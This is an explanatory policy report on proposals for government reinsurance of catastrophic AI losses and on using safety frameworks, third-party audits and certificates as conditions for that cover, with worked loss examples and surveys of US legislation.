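# Safety Frameworks, Audits and Certification as Conditions for Public AI Reinsurance

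## Public reinsurance for AI losses and why it might carry conditions

Public reinsurance, or a backstop, is a government's promise to pay losses above the amount that private insurers or the responsible company must bear. Governments have made such promises for terrorism and nuclear accidents, where one event can cost more than private insurers will put at risk. In 2026, policy researchers and people in the insurance industry proposed the same for artificial intelligence. They are partly concerned about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because thousands of other businesses now depend on a handful of those models. Some proposals would cover only developers that meet safety conditions.

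### How insurers and governments divide a large loss

An insurer cannot safely keep the whole of a very large risk, so it buys insurance of its own, called reinsurance. The contracts usually divide a loss into layers by size. The customer pays the bottom layer, the insurer pays the next, and the reinsurer pays the one above that. A government backstop covers the top layer.

Suppose a developer owes damages after an AI accident. The developer and its private insurers pay the first $1 billion, called the private retention, and the government pays the next $20 billion, called the public layer. If the damages are L billion dollars, the government pays nothing when L is 1 or less, and otherwise pays (L − 1) billion dollars or $20 billion, whichever is smaller.

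| Total loss | Developer and private insurers | Government | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $11 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| $30 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion | $9 billion |

The law determines who bears the last $9 billion. The developer might owe it until it runs out of money, or a statute might cap the developer's liability and leave victims to bear the rest unless the legislature later votes to cover it.

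### Why private insurers hold back

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often a loss will happen and what it will cost. For fires and car crashes, it has decades of claims to work from. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has a short and very uneven loss record. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for a Washington think tank, lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that the developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. None of these was the kind of catastrophe a public backstop is meant to cover, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of a power grid, so insurers can learn very little from them about how often a loss might reach the public layer. Insurers could work from scenarios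 instead. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This can help insurers estimate the damage in a given scenario, but it is less useful for estimating the scenario's probability.

Insurers may also face many claims with one cause. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error. It expects to pay about $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, the bill will rarely pass $130 million. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and the errors come from one defect in it, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance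 broker Aon, who describes this as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that insurers cannot afford.

The third limit is capital. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion private retention in the example, so a developer in its position would have to fund most of that retention itself. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurance capacity, Sellers reported in October (*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

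In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against the actuary Baruch Berliner's nine 1982 criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. It found the most serious problems with the largest possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know far more about their own use of AI than insurers do. CSIS treats information asymmetry as the most fundamental of the failures, and it is the one that a safety condition might fix. An audit might show insurers what they are covering, though it would not increase their capital.

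Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much AI liability and that dedicated AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from tiny beginnings to a US business of $16.6 billion. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary AI claims need public money. The argument is weaker for extreme losses, since a single event that used up the public layer in the example would cost more than $16.6 billion. The July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose 37 co-authors include insurers and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction. It describes AI cover with limits in the billions as achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but expects catastrophic risks to need special instruments, possibly including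 government backstops.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers prepared to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to bar any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could be enough to void the cover. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80 per cent of such requests. In July Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.

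These figures count permissions to use exclusions, so the cover actually lost may be much smaller. AIG, for example, obtained the right to use an exclusion but said that it had no current plans to do so. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, found no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions. The largest group of insurers in RAND's account had neither excluded AI nor agreed to cover it. Insurers call this silent cover, and a customer may learn only in court what it covers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that more than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure falls under silent cover. The company sells AI policies, so it gains if silent cover looks inadequate.

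Munich Re and several specialist firms sell policies that expressly cover AI, but the specialists cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported in October that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" when he warned against broad AI exclusions.

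The exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, while developers cannot buy enough cover. A backstop for developers would therefore not, by itself, restore the AI cover that a hospital's insurer had withdrawn.

### What free public cover does to care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. To see how large the effect can be in the layered example, suppose a developer runs a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident costing $11 billion, and a safety measure costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would cut the expected annual loss by $55 million, from $110 million to $55 million. This saving exceeds the measure's cost, so a developer that had to pay the whole loss would buy it.

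If the government covers the public layer for free, the developer and its insurers stand to lose only the first $1 billion. Spending $50 million on the safety measure would then reduce their expected loss by only $5 million, from $10 million to $5 million. The other $50 million of benefit would go to taxpayers, whose expected bill would fall from $100 million to $50 million, and the developer has no financial reason to consider it. The incentive is even weaker for measures that limit the damage after an accident. A shutdown procedure that reduced an $11 billion loss to $2 billion would save the government $9 billion but save the developer and its insurers nothing, because they would still lose the first $1 billion.

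However, free cover can only remove an incentive that already exists. A developer with only $4 billion cannot lose $11 billion. Without any backstop, the measure would reduce the developer's own expected loss from $40 million to $20 million, so it would still decline to spend $50 million on it. For such a company, a safety condition on public cover could produce more care than ordinary liability does, if the company wants the cover.

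A flat premium would not help, since the developer would pay the same with or without the measure. The government could restore the developer's reason to take the measure by lowering the premium by $50 million once it did, or by withholding cover until then. Either way, the government would need to know whether the measure is in place and whether it works.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to be the most eager to buy cover when its price does not reflect their risk. Suppose one developer has a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of the $11 billion accident and another has a 1.8 per cent chance. The public layer's expected cost is $20 million for the safer company and $180 million for the riskier one. If the government charges each the average, $100 million, the safer company may well decline the cover, leaving the government to collect $100 million against an expected cost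 of $180 million. Free cover would keep both companies in the scheme but give the riskier one a subsidy nine times as large. The Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers found hints of adverse selection, as heavy users of generative AI and firms that had already had serious incidents tended to show more interest in insurance. The evidence is slight, because those firms may just have more to insure.

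### Two American backstops

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism, either expressly or because they did not exclude it (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). AI cover was in much the same state in 2026. After the attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers may decline, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack that it certifies (set out in part in InsureReinsure, 2026, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*). The programme has never paid a claim. It expires in December 2027, and by late September 2026 both chambers of Congress had passed seven-year extensions that differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026,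 *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

The Act sets no security standard for policyholders. An office tower's policy can have federal money behind it whether or not the building has guards. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence of moral hazard and warns that the programme works in practice as a subsidy. The lack of a standard is easier to defend for terrorism than it would be for AI, because a tower's owner has little influence over whether anyone tries to attack it, whereas an AI developer builds the thing that causes the loss.

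Nuclear power has a different arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site. If damage to the public exceeds that, the operators of all large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this second layer holds about $15 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry's liability is capped at that total. Congress would decide on any further compensation, but the Act provides no source of money for it. So for large reactors, the industry provides most of the guaranteed money, while the public contributes by capping the industry's liability and is expected to help with larger losses, though no funds are set aside for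 this. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster have passed $90 billion, while liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Price-Anderson covers companies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed to run reactors. Because nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence, the licence's safety rules bind every operator in the pool, and none can opt out of the pool to save money. The Department of Energy ties public money to safety rules even more closely. It may indemnify the contractors that run its nuclear sites for their whole liability, up to $16.6 billion per incident, and it can fine them for safety violations.

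### The position in December 2026

No government appears to have enacted public reinsurance for AI losses by early December 2026. In the United States, a federal backstop was still a proposal, and CSIS advised Congress to prepare one in stages, after better loss data existed. China came closest in March 2026, when four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national risk-reserve system, with pilots in three regions. These guidelines set a direction for insurers but do not commit the state to pay a developer's losses above a stated sum. Older schemes might also cover some AI losses. The US terrorism programme, for example, applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, but not to accidents unrelated to terrorism.

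A government without a reinsurance scheme may still end up paying for AI losses. Japan had to intervene financially after Fukushima, and a state facing thousands of uncompensated victims of an AI accident would come under the same pressure. By then it would be too late to impose conditions on the developer. This is probably the strongest practical reason to set them in advance, while the developer still wants coverage that the government can withhold.

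Withholding cover can hurt victims more than it hurts the developer, though. If a developer fails the test, keeps operating and causes an $11 billion loss with $4 billion in the bank, the people it harmed are left $7 billion short. Nuclear law largely avoids this problem because an operator that loses its licence must also stop running the reactor. Without a licensing system, an AI backstop would have to rely on developers wanting cover, and on evidence that can distinguish careful developers from careless ones before anything goes wrong.

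## Proposals that tie cover or legal protection to safety conditions

The published proposals for an AI backstop contain few safety tests, and the most detailed proposal relies on price instead. The closest thing to an eligibility test appears in laws and bills that protect a company from lawsuits if it meets safety conditions. Like a backstop, these liability shields reward developers by sparing them the cost of a disaster, but they leave that cost with the victims rather than passing it to taxpayers.

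### A compulsory scheme with no audit

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers directly against disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Any developer training a model above a set level of effective compute (the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the estimated risk.

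A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the insured developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey. Trout would pay respondents under a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 40 per cent of experts put the yearly chance of some disaster above 1 in 1,000, while respondents predicted on average that only 25 per cent would. Experts who gave that answer gain, because its score is the logarithm of 40/25, which is positive. The opposite answer has a negative score, because 60 per cent gave it and respondents predicted 75 per cent. Respondents do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their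 own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so someone who holds a view will usually expect the rest to underestimate how common it is. This works only if respondents believe that most of the others are honest too.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and would make sure that most respondents were independent experts. The government would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

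Trout prefers the survey to inspections because it should cost less and would let developers reveal how risky their secret work is without revealing the work itself. Apart from the fee, the scheme's only entry condition is that a developer must have taken part in the latest survey before it trains a new frontier model, so there is no audit to pass.

Trout calls for more empirical tests of the scoring rule, but even a perfect rule would only make experts report their opinions honestly, and they have no record of AI disasters to check those opinions against. The fee may also fail to reward better safeguards. Trout criticises nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could cut its fee only by designing a smaller plant. But Trout's sample survey question asks about the risk from an AI trained with a given amount of compute. If every question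 took that form, developers using the same amount of compute would pay the same fee, whatever their safeguards. Trout also mentions individual fees, which would solve this problem if the experts knew enough about each company.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a layer of compulsory private insurance below the government's coverage, modeled on nuclear power insurance. Trout stresses that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

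*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends compulsory insurance, but only for certain uses of AI. It recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Weil has separately proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones, so that a developer would pay for disaster risk while it still has money. Trout doubts that this would survive a constitutional challenge in the United States and expects courts' estimates of disaster risk to vary widely.

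### Safety conditions in the 2025 and 2026 proposals

The clearest link between audits and cover is in the private market. When the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would combine a safety standard, audits in which independent auditors try to make AI agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the agent appears. The company argues that cheaper cover gives businesses a financial reason to make their systems safer. According to CSIS, it insures only customers certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check them every quarter. A customer that fails loses a private policy, and the government has no role in the arrangement.

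*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which the same company led, extends the idea to public money. A government that promised in advance to cover extreme losses could make demands in return, which "might include security requirements", disclosure rules or premiums. According to the report, cover for extreme risks is also likely to involve standards and audits. The report explicitly suggests that a backstop should carry conditions, but it calls this discussion preliminary and does not specify what assessment a developer would have to pass or what would happen if it failed.

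Another three-layer design would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would pay recurring losses, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme events, with eligibility criteria that could change over time.

CSIS recommends a federal backstop that would pay only after a private retention and an industry-funded pool were exhausted. It cites *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which sketches a retention of roughly $500 million and a pool in the low tens of billions, but considers the order of the layers more important than the amounts. CSIS also recommends that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems against safety standards. It presents the backstop and IVO licensing as separate measures that governments could adopt independently. A natural way to combine them, though not one CSIS proposes,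 would be to require an IVO's approval before a developer could use the backstop. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, paid for the CSIS paper.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that a well-designed backstop could raise minimum safety standards, but that a poorly designed one would create severe moral hazard. It leaves the design to further research.

The US government has considered security conditions for a similar scheme. In September 2022 the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, asked for public comment on whether catastrophic cyber incidents called for a federal insurance response, how the government might encourage or require policyholders to adopt security measures, and how it could limit moral hazard. In 2026 the Treasury returned to cyber risk in its review of the terrorism insurance programme. The Washington think tank FDD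 (2026) responded to three of the Treasury's questions, on the programme's effect on cyber losses, ways to persuade more businesses to buy cover, and the supply of private reinsurance. None was about security standards for policyholders. The case for a cyber backstop is mostly about capacity. FDD (2025) argued that federal reinsurance would lower insurers' cost of capital, because a cyberattack can hit customers in every region and industry at once.

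### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed during a terrorist attack. The Department of Homeland Security vets products at two levels.

For the first level, designation, the seller must satisfy the department that its product is useful and effective against terrorism, and must carry liability insurance in an amount the department sets. If terrorists strike while the product is in use, the seller's liability is capped at that amount, and victims cannot obtain punitive damages. The second level, certification, requires a further review of whether the product performs as intended, meets its specifications and is safe to use. A court will then presume that the seller has a complete defence. A plaintiff can defeat this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when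 it gave the department information.

CSIS recommends a similar federal qualification framework for AI. Suppose a developer had to carry $300 million of insurance, about as much as OpenAI reportedly has for emerging AI risks, and an accident caused $11 billion in damage. Under the Act's rules, a designated developer would owe at most $300 million, leaving victims at least $10.7 billion short, and a certified developer might owe nothing.

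A conventional government backstop could not fill that gap on its own. Insurers and reinsurers pay only towards what the company legally owes, so they would pay nothing if a law removed its liability. Any scheme that combined a liability shield with public cover would need to pay victims directly.

### California's SB 813 and the verification laws

Ball (2025) proposed a bargain for frontier AI like the one in the SAFETY Act. Developers could voluntarily seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and in return the law would protect them from liability when customers misuse their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813.

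The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered a similar exchange. The state attorney general would designate private certifiers, and a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its AI was certified when the harm occurred. The only exception would be for claims of intentional misconduct. In its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee criticised this approach, arguing that immunity discourages care and forces injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself.

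By July 2026 the bill had changed completely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which a state commission would write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise in every industry that uses AI.

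A third version of the bill dropped the commission too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. Developers do not have to hire one. The text no longer includes the defence to liability. If someone sues, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit therefore gives a developer some evidence to show a court, which is far less protection than immunity.

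Connecticut made a similar choice in June 2026. From July 2027 it may license up to five IVOs in a voluntary pilot, and verification will have defined evidentiary weight in civil cases. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August, would give developers much more protection. A court would presume that a verified developer was not liable for harms in the risk category the IVO had checked. According to CSIS, a plaintiff could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or of serious misrepresentation or concealment.

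### Protection for publishing documents

Two other bills would protect developers that publish safety information, whether or not an outsider had checked it.

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect an AI developer from civil liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose immunity only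 for later harm that the delay caused. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and a year later it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harm", which includes the losses that a backstop is supposed to cover. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, must have published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and must have published a report on its tests. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by an AI acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

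The bill would not require an audit, and the protocol would only have to describe "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors. A developer would be exempt from the publication requirements if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow certain EU requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

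Because of this threshold, a qualifying developer under SB 3444 could owe damages for an accident that destroyed $900 million of property but nothing for one that destroyed $11 billion. It would have little financial reason to prevent a large accident from becoming a catastrophic one. In the layered example, by contrast, a developer and its insurers pay the first $1 billion of an $11 billion loss.

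OpenAI supported the bill, PPC Land (2026) reported. The state senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the day of its last deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS criticizes the law for attaching no legal consequence to an audit's results.

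### Who must comply, and what failure costs

| Scheme | Status | Who takes part | Main condition | Cost of not meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's state indemnity | Proposal, 2024 | All developers above a compute threshold | Pay the fee and join the expert survey | May not train a new frontier model |
| SAFETY Act | Law since 2002 | Sellers of anti-terrorism products that apply | Pass federal vetting and carry insurance | Ordinary liability |
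| California SB 813 | Takes effect January 2027 | Developers that choose an audit | An audit under a recognised standard | Less evidence to show a court |
| Connecticut pilot | Begins July 2027 | Companies that seek verification | Verification by a licensed IVO | Less evidence to show a court |
| Ohio HB 628 | In committee, August 2026 | Companies that seek verification | Verification by a licensed IVO | Ordinary liability |
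| RISE Act | In committee, June 2026 | Developers whose AI licensed professionals use | Publish and update documents | Ordinary liability |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in committee, May 2026 | Frontier developers | Publish a protocol and report, and follow the protocol | Ordinary liability |

In every scheme here except Trout's, a developer that fails the safety conditions is in about the same legal position as if the scheme did not exist. Its incentive to meet the conditions therefore depends on how much it wants to avoid that position. This is a serious weakness for extreme losses, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose.

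### Whether exclusion would deter

The developer in the earlier example faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of an $11 billion accident, and a $50 million safety measure would halve that chance. Suppose the government offers free cover above the first $1 billion, but only to developers that adopt the measure.

A developer with $11 billion to lose has an expected loss of $110 million a year if it ignores the offer. If it complies, it spends $50 million on the measure and expects to bear $5 million of the damage, a total of $55 million, so it will comply.

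A developer with only $4 billion to lose has an expected loss of $40 million if it ignores the offer. Complying would still cost $55 million, so it will stay out, run the full risk and leave victims to bear most of the damage. Complying saves money only for developers with more than $5.5 billion to lose. The richer company will therefore meet the condition, though it would have bought the measure even without a backstop, while the company that ordinary liability already deters least will not. Charging a premium for the cover would raise the $5.5 billion threshold.

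The calculation assumes that a developer cares only about its average loss. A developer worried about bankruptcy would pay more for cover, and its investors or large customers might insist on it. Oil shipping shows how powerful such demands can be. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for Iranian cargoes in 2012, the ships could not unload and Iran's exports plummeted. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model online without showing anyone proof of insurance.

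The developer may also expect the government to rescue it. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from disaster victims or to let a critical industry fail, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the same point. If the developer with $11 billion believed that the government would probably pay the whole bill anyway, its expected loss outside the scheme would fall below $55 million and it would no longer comply.

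However, compensating victims affects this calculation differently from rescuing the company. A government can compensate the people harmed by an excluded developer and then pursue the developer for the money. After an $11 billion accident at the $4 billion company, the victims would receive full compensation, taxpayers would lose at least $7 billion, and the company would lose everything. Its incentives would be the same as if the government had refused to help anyone. Exclusion would also be more credible, because the government could enforce it without abandoning victims.

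A rescue is harder to rule out when thousands of businesses depend on the company's models. The government might keep the service running while making shareholders absorb the losses, but investors would have to believe in advance that it would.

### The case for mandatory cover

If developers can avoid a safety condition by declining public cover, the government could make cover compulsory. The $4 billion developer could then no longer save money by staying out. Trout's scheme makes cover compulsory, and nuclear operators are already required to carry it.

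If developers need cover to operate and must pass an audit to get it, the audit becomes a licensing test, and a developer that fails has to shut down. This makes the condition much stronger, but it also makes mistakes more harmful, because an auditor who wrongly fails a safe developer takes its models away from everyone who uses them. Regulators may therefore hesitate to fail anyone. Trout avoids a pass mark by covering every participating developer and charging riskier ones more, although a company that could not afford the fee would still have to stop training frontier models.

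A government could also require the audit and leave insurance voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The discussion draft that preceded it included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. Free public cover in the example is worth $100 million a year to the developer that could pay for the whole accident, and $30 million to the one with $4 billion. The fine would give both companies a much stronger reason to comply than the loss of cover would, if the government was willing to impose it.

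## What a framework, an audit and a certificate each show

A government that wants to withhold cover from careless developers must decide what evidence of care to accept. It could ask for a safety framework, a third-party audit or a certificate. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, so it shows what the developer intends to do. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. The audit shows what the auditors found in what they examined. A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a company, process or product meets a standard, and how much it shows depends on that standard.

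### Four questions about a developer

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend two weeks before each release trying to make the model help with a biological weapon, and that it will hold back any model that does. An insurer would want to know whether such a framework exists, whether it is adequate, whether the developer follows it, and whether the safeguards reduce risk. The answers to these questions can differ. The experts may test for two weeks before every release, but that may be too short to find the dangerous behaviour. Even a thorough test would not reduce the risk much if criminals could steal the model and remove its safeguards.

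| Question | Published framework | Audit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a framework exist? | Yes | Yes | Only if the standard requires one |
| Is it adequate? | Readers can judge the text | Auditors can judge it against their criteria | Only if the standard is itself adequate |
| Does the developer follow it? | No evidence | Yes, for the systems and period examined | Only if assessors check this |
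| Do the safeguards reduce risk? | No evidence | Some evidence, if auditors test them | Some evidence, if assessors test them |

### Grades for published frameworks

Anyone can check whether a safety framework exists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve developers that have published one. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require them.

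Two non-profits have tried the harder task of judging whether the frameworks are adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company's framework on how it identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. SaferAI, a French organisation, published scores in July 2025 based on 65 criteria. A score of 0 per cent on a criterion meant that the framework did not mention it, and 100 per cent meant exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

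| Developer | Has a published framework | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | SaferAI score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | 22% |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 18% |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | – |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | – |
| Mistral | No | F | F | – |

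If a government required only that a framework exist, xAI would qualify for cover, although it scored just one step higher for its framework than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to release decisions. It also found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release.

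SaferAI rated every company's risk management as weak or worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) seems to reuse SaferAI's criteria. It also uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and applies them to twelve developers. It gives a supporting quotation and reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so a developer could see where it lost marks.

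This would matter if cover worth $100 million a year depended on the result. The Future of Life Institute's experts explained their grades in writing, but each could weight the evidence as they saw fit, so a developer could not predict what would earn a pass. The overall grade would be an even worse test, because it partly reflects whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The two graders also disagree about whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks third, possibly because their assessments were a year apart.

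Both exercises mostly measure what developers have written down or disclosed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the institute's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

### What auditors examine at each assurance level

An outsider needs access to a developer's internal information to learn whether the developer follows its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. Its co-authors include Trout, Weil and Ball, who wrote three of the insurance and liability proposals described earlier.

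| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What a favourable finding might show | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Standard tests revealed no dangerous capability | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
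| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training logs, decision records, staff from several departments | The company followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed large training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
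| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on computer chips, unannounced inspections | The company complies even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose a developer that reported only its best results. They also compare the model they examined with the one customers use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

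An assurance level measures how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A law that required an "AAL-2 audit" for public cover would therefore have to specify which findings count as a pass. Otherwise, a developer could qualify even if the audit found serious failings.

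An AAL-1 audit also covers much less than a backstop would. Brundage and colleagues warn about "portfolio blindness," where auditors examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier system, such as an internal research model with fewer restrictions. The auditors' finding about the product would be true, but the government would be insuring the company against accidents with both systems. The government could restrict cover to the audited product, but that would leave the riskier system without reinsurance.

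Cost is a poor reason to settle for AAL-1. A basic AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million, while free public cover can be worth $100 million a year in the running example. A stronger reason is that there may not be enough qualified auditors, or secure enough ways to give them access. However, both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors, and an insurer with $20 billion at stake has good reason to question that.

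### Certificates for process and for behaviour

Assessors can check how a company manages its AI or how the AI behaves. In a process check, they might look for a signed record that a manager reviewed the safety tests before release. In a behaviour test, they would attack the model themselves and see what it did. A company could have perfect records and a dangerous model, or a model that happens to behave well and no reliable way to notice if the next one does not.

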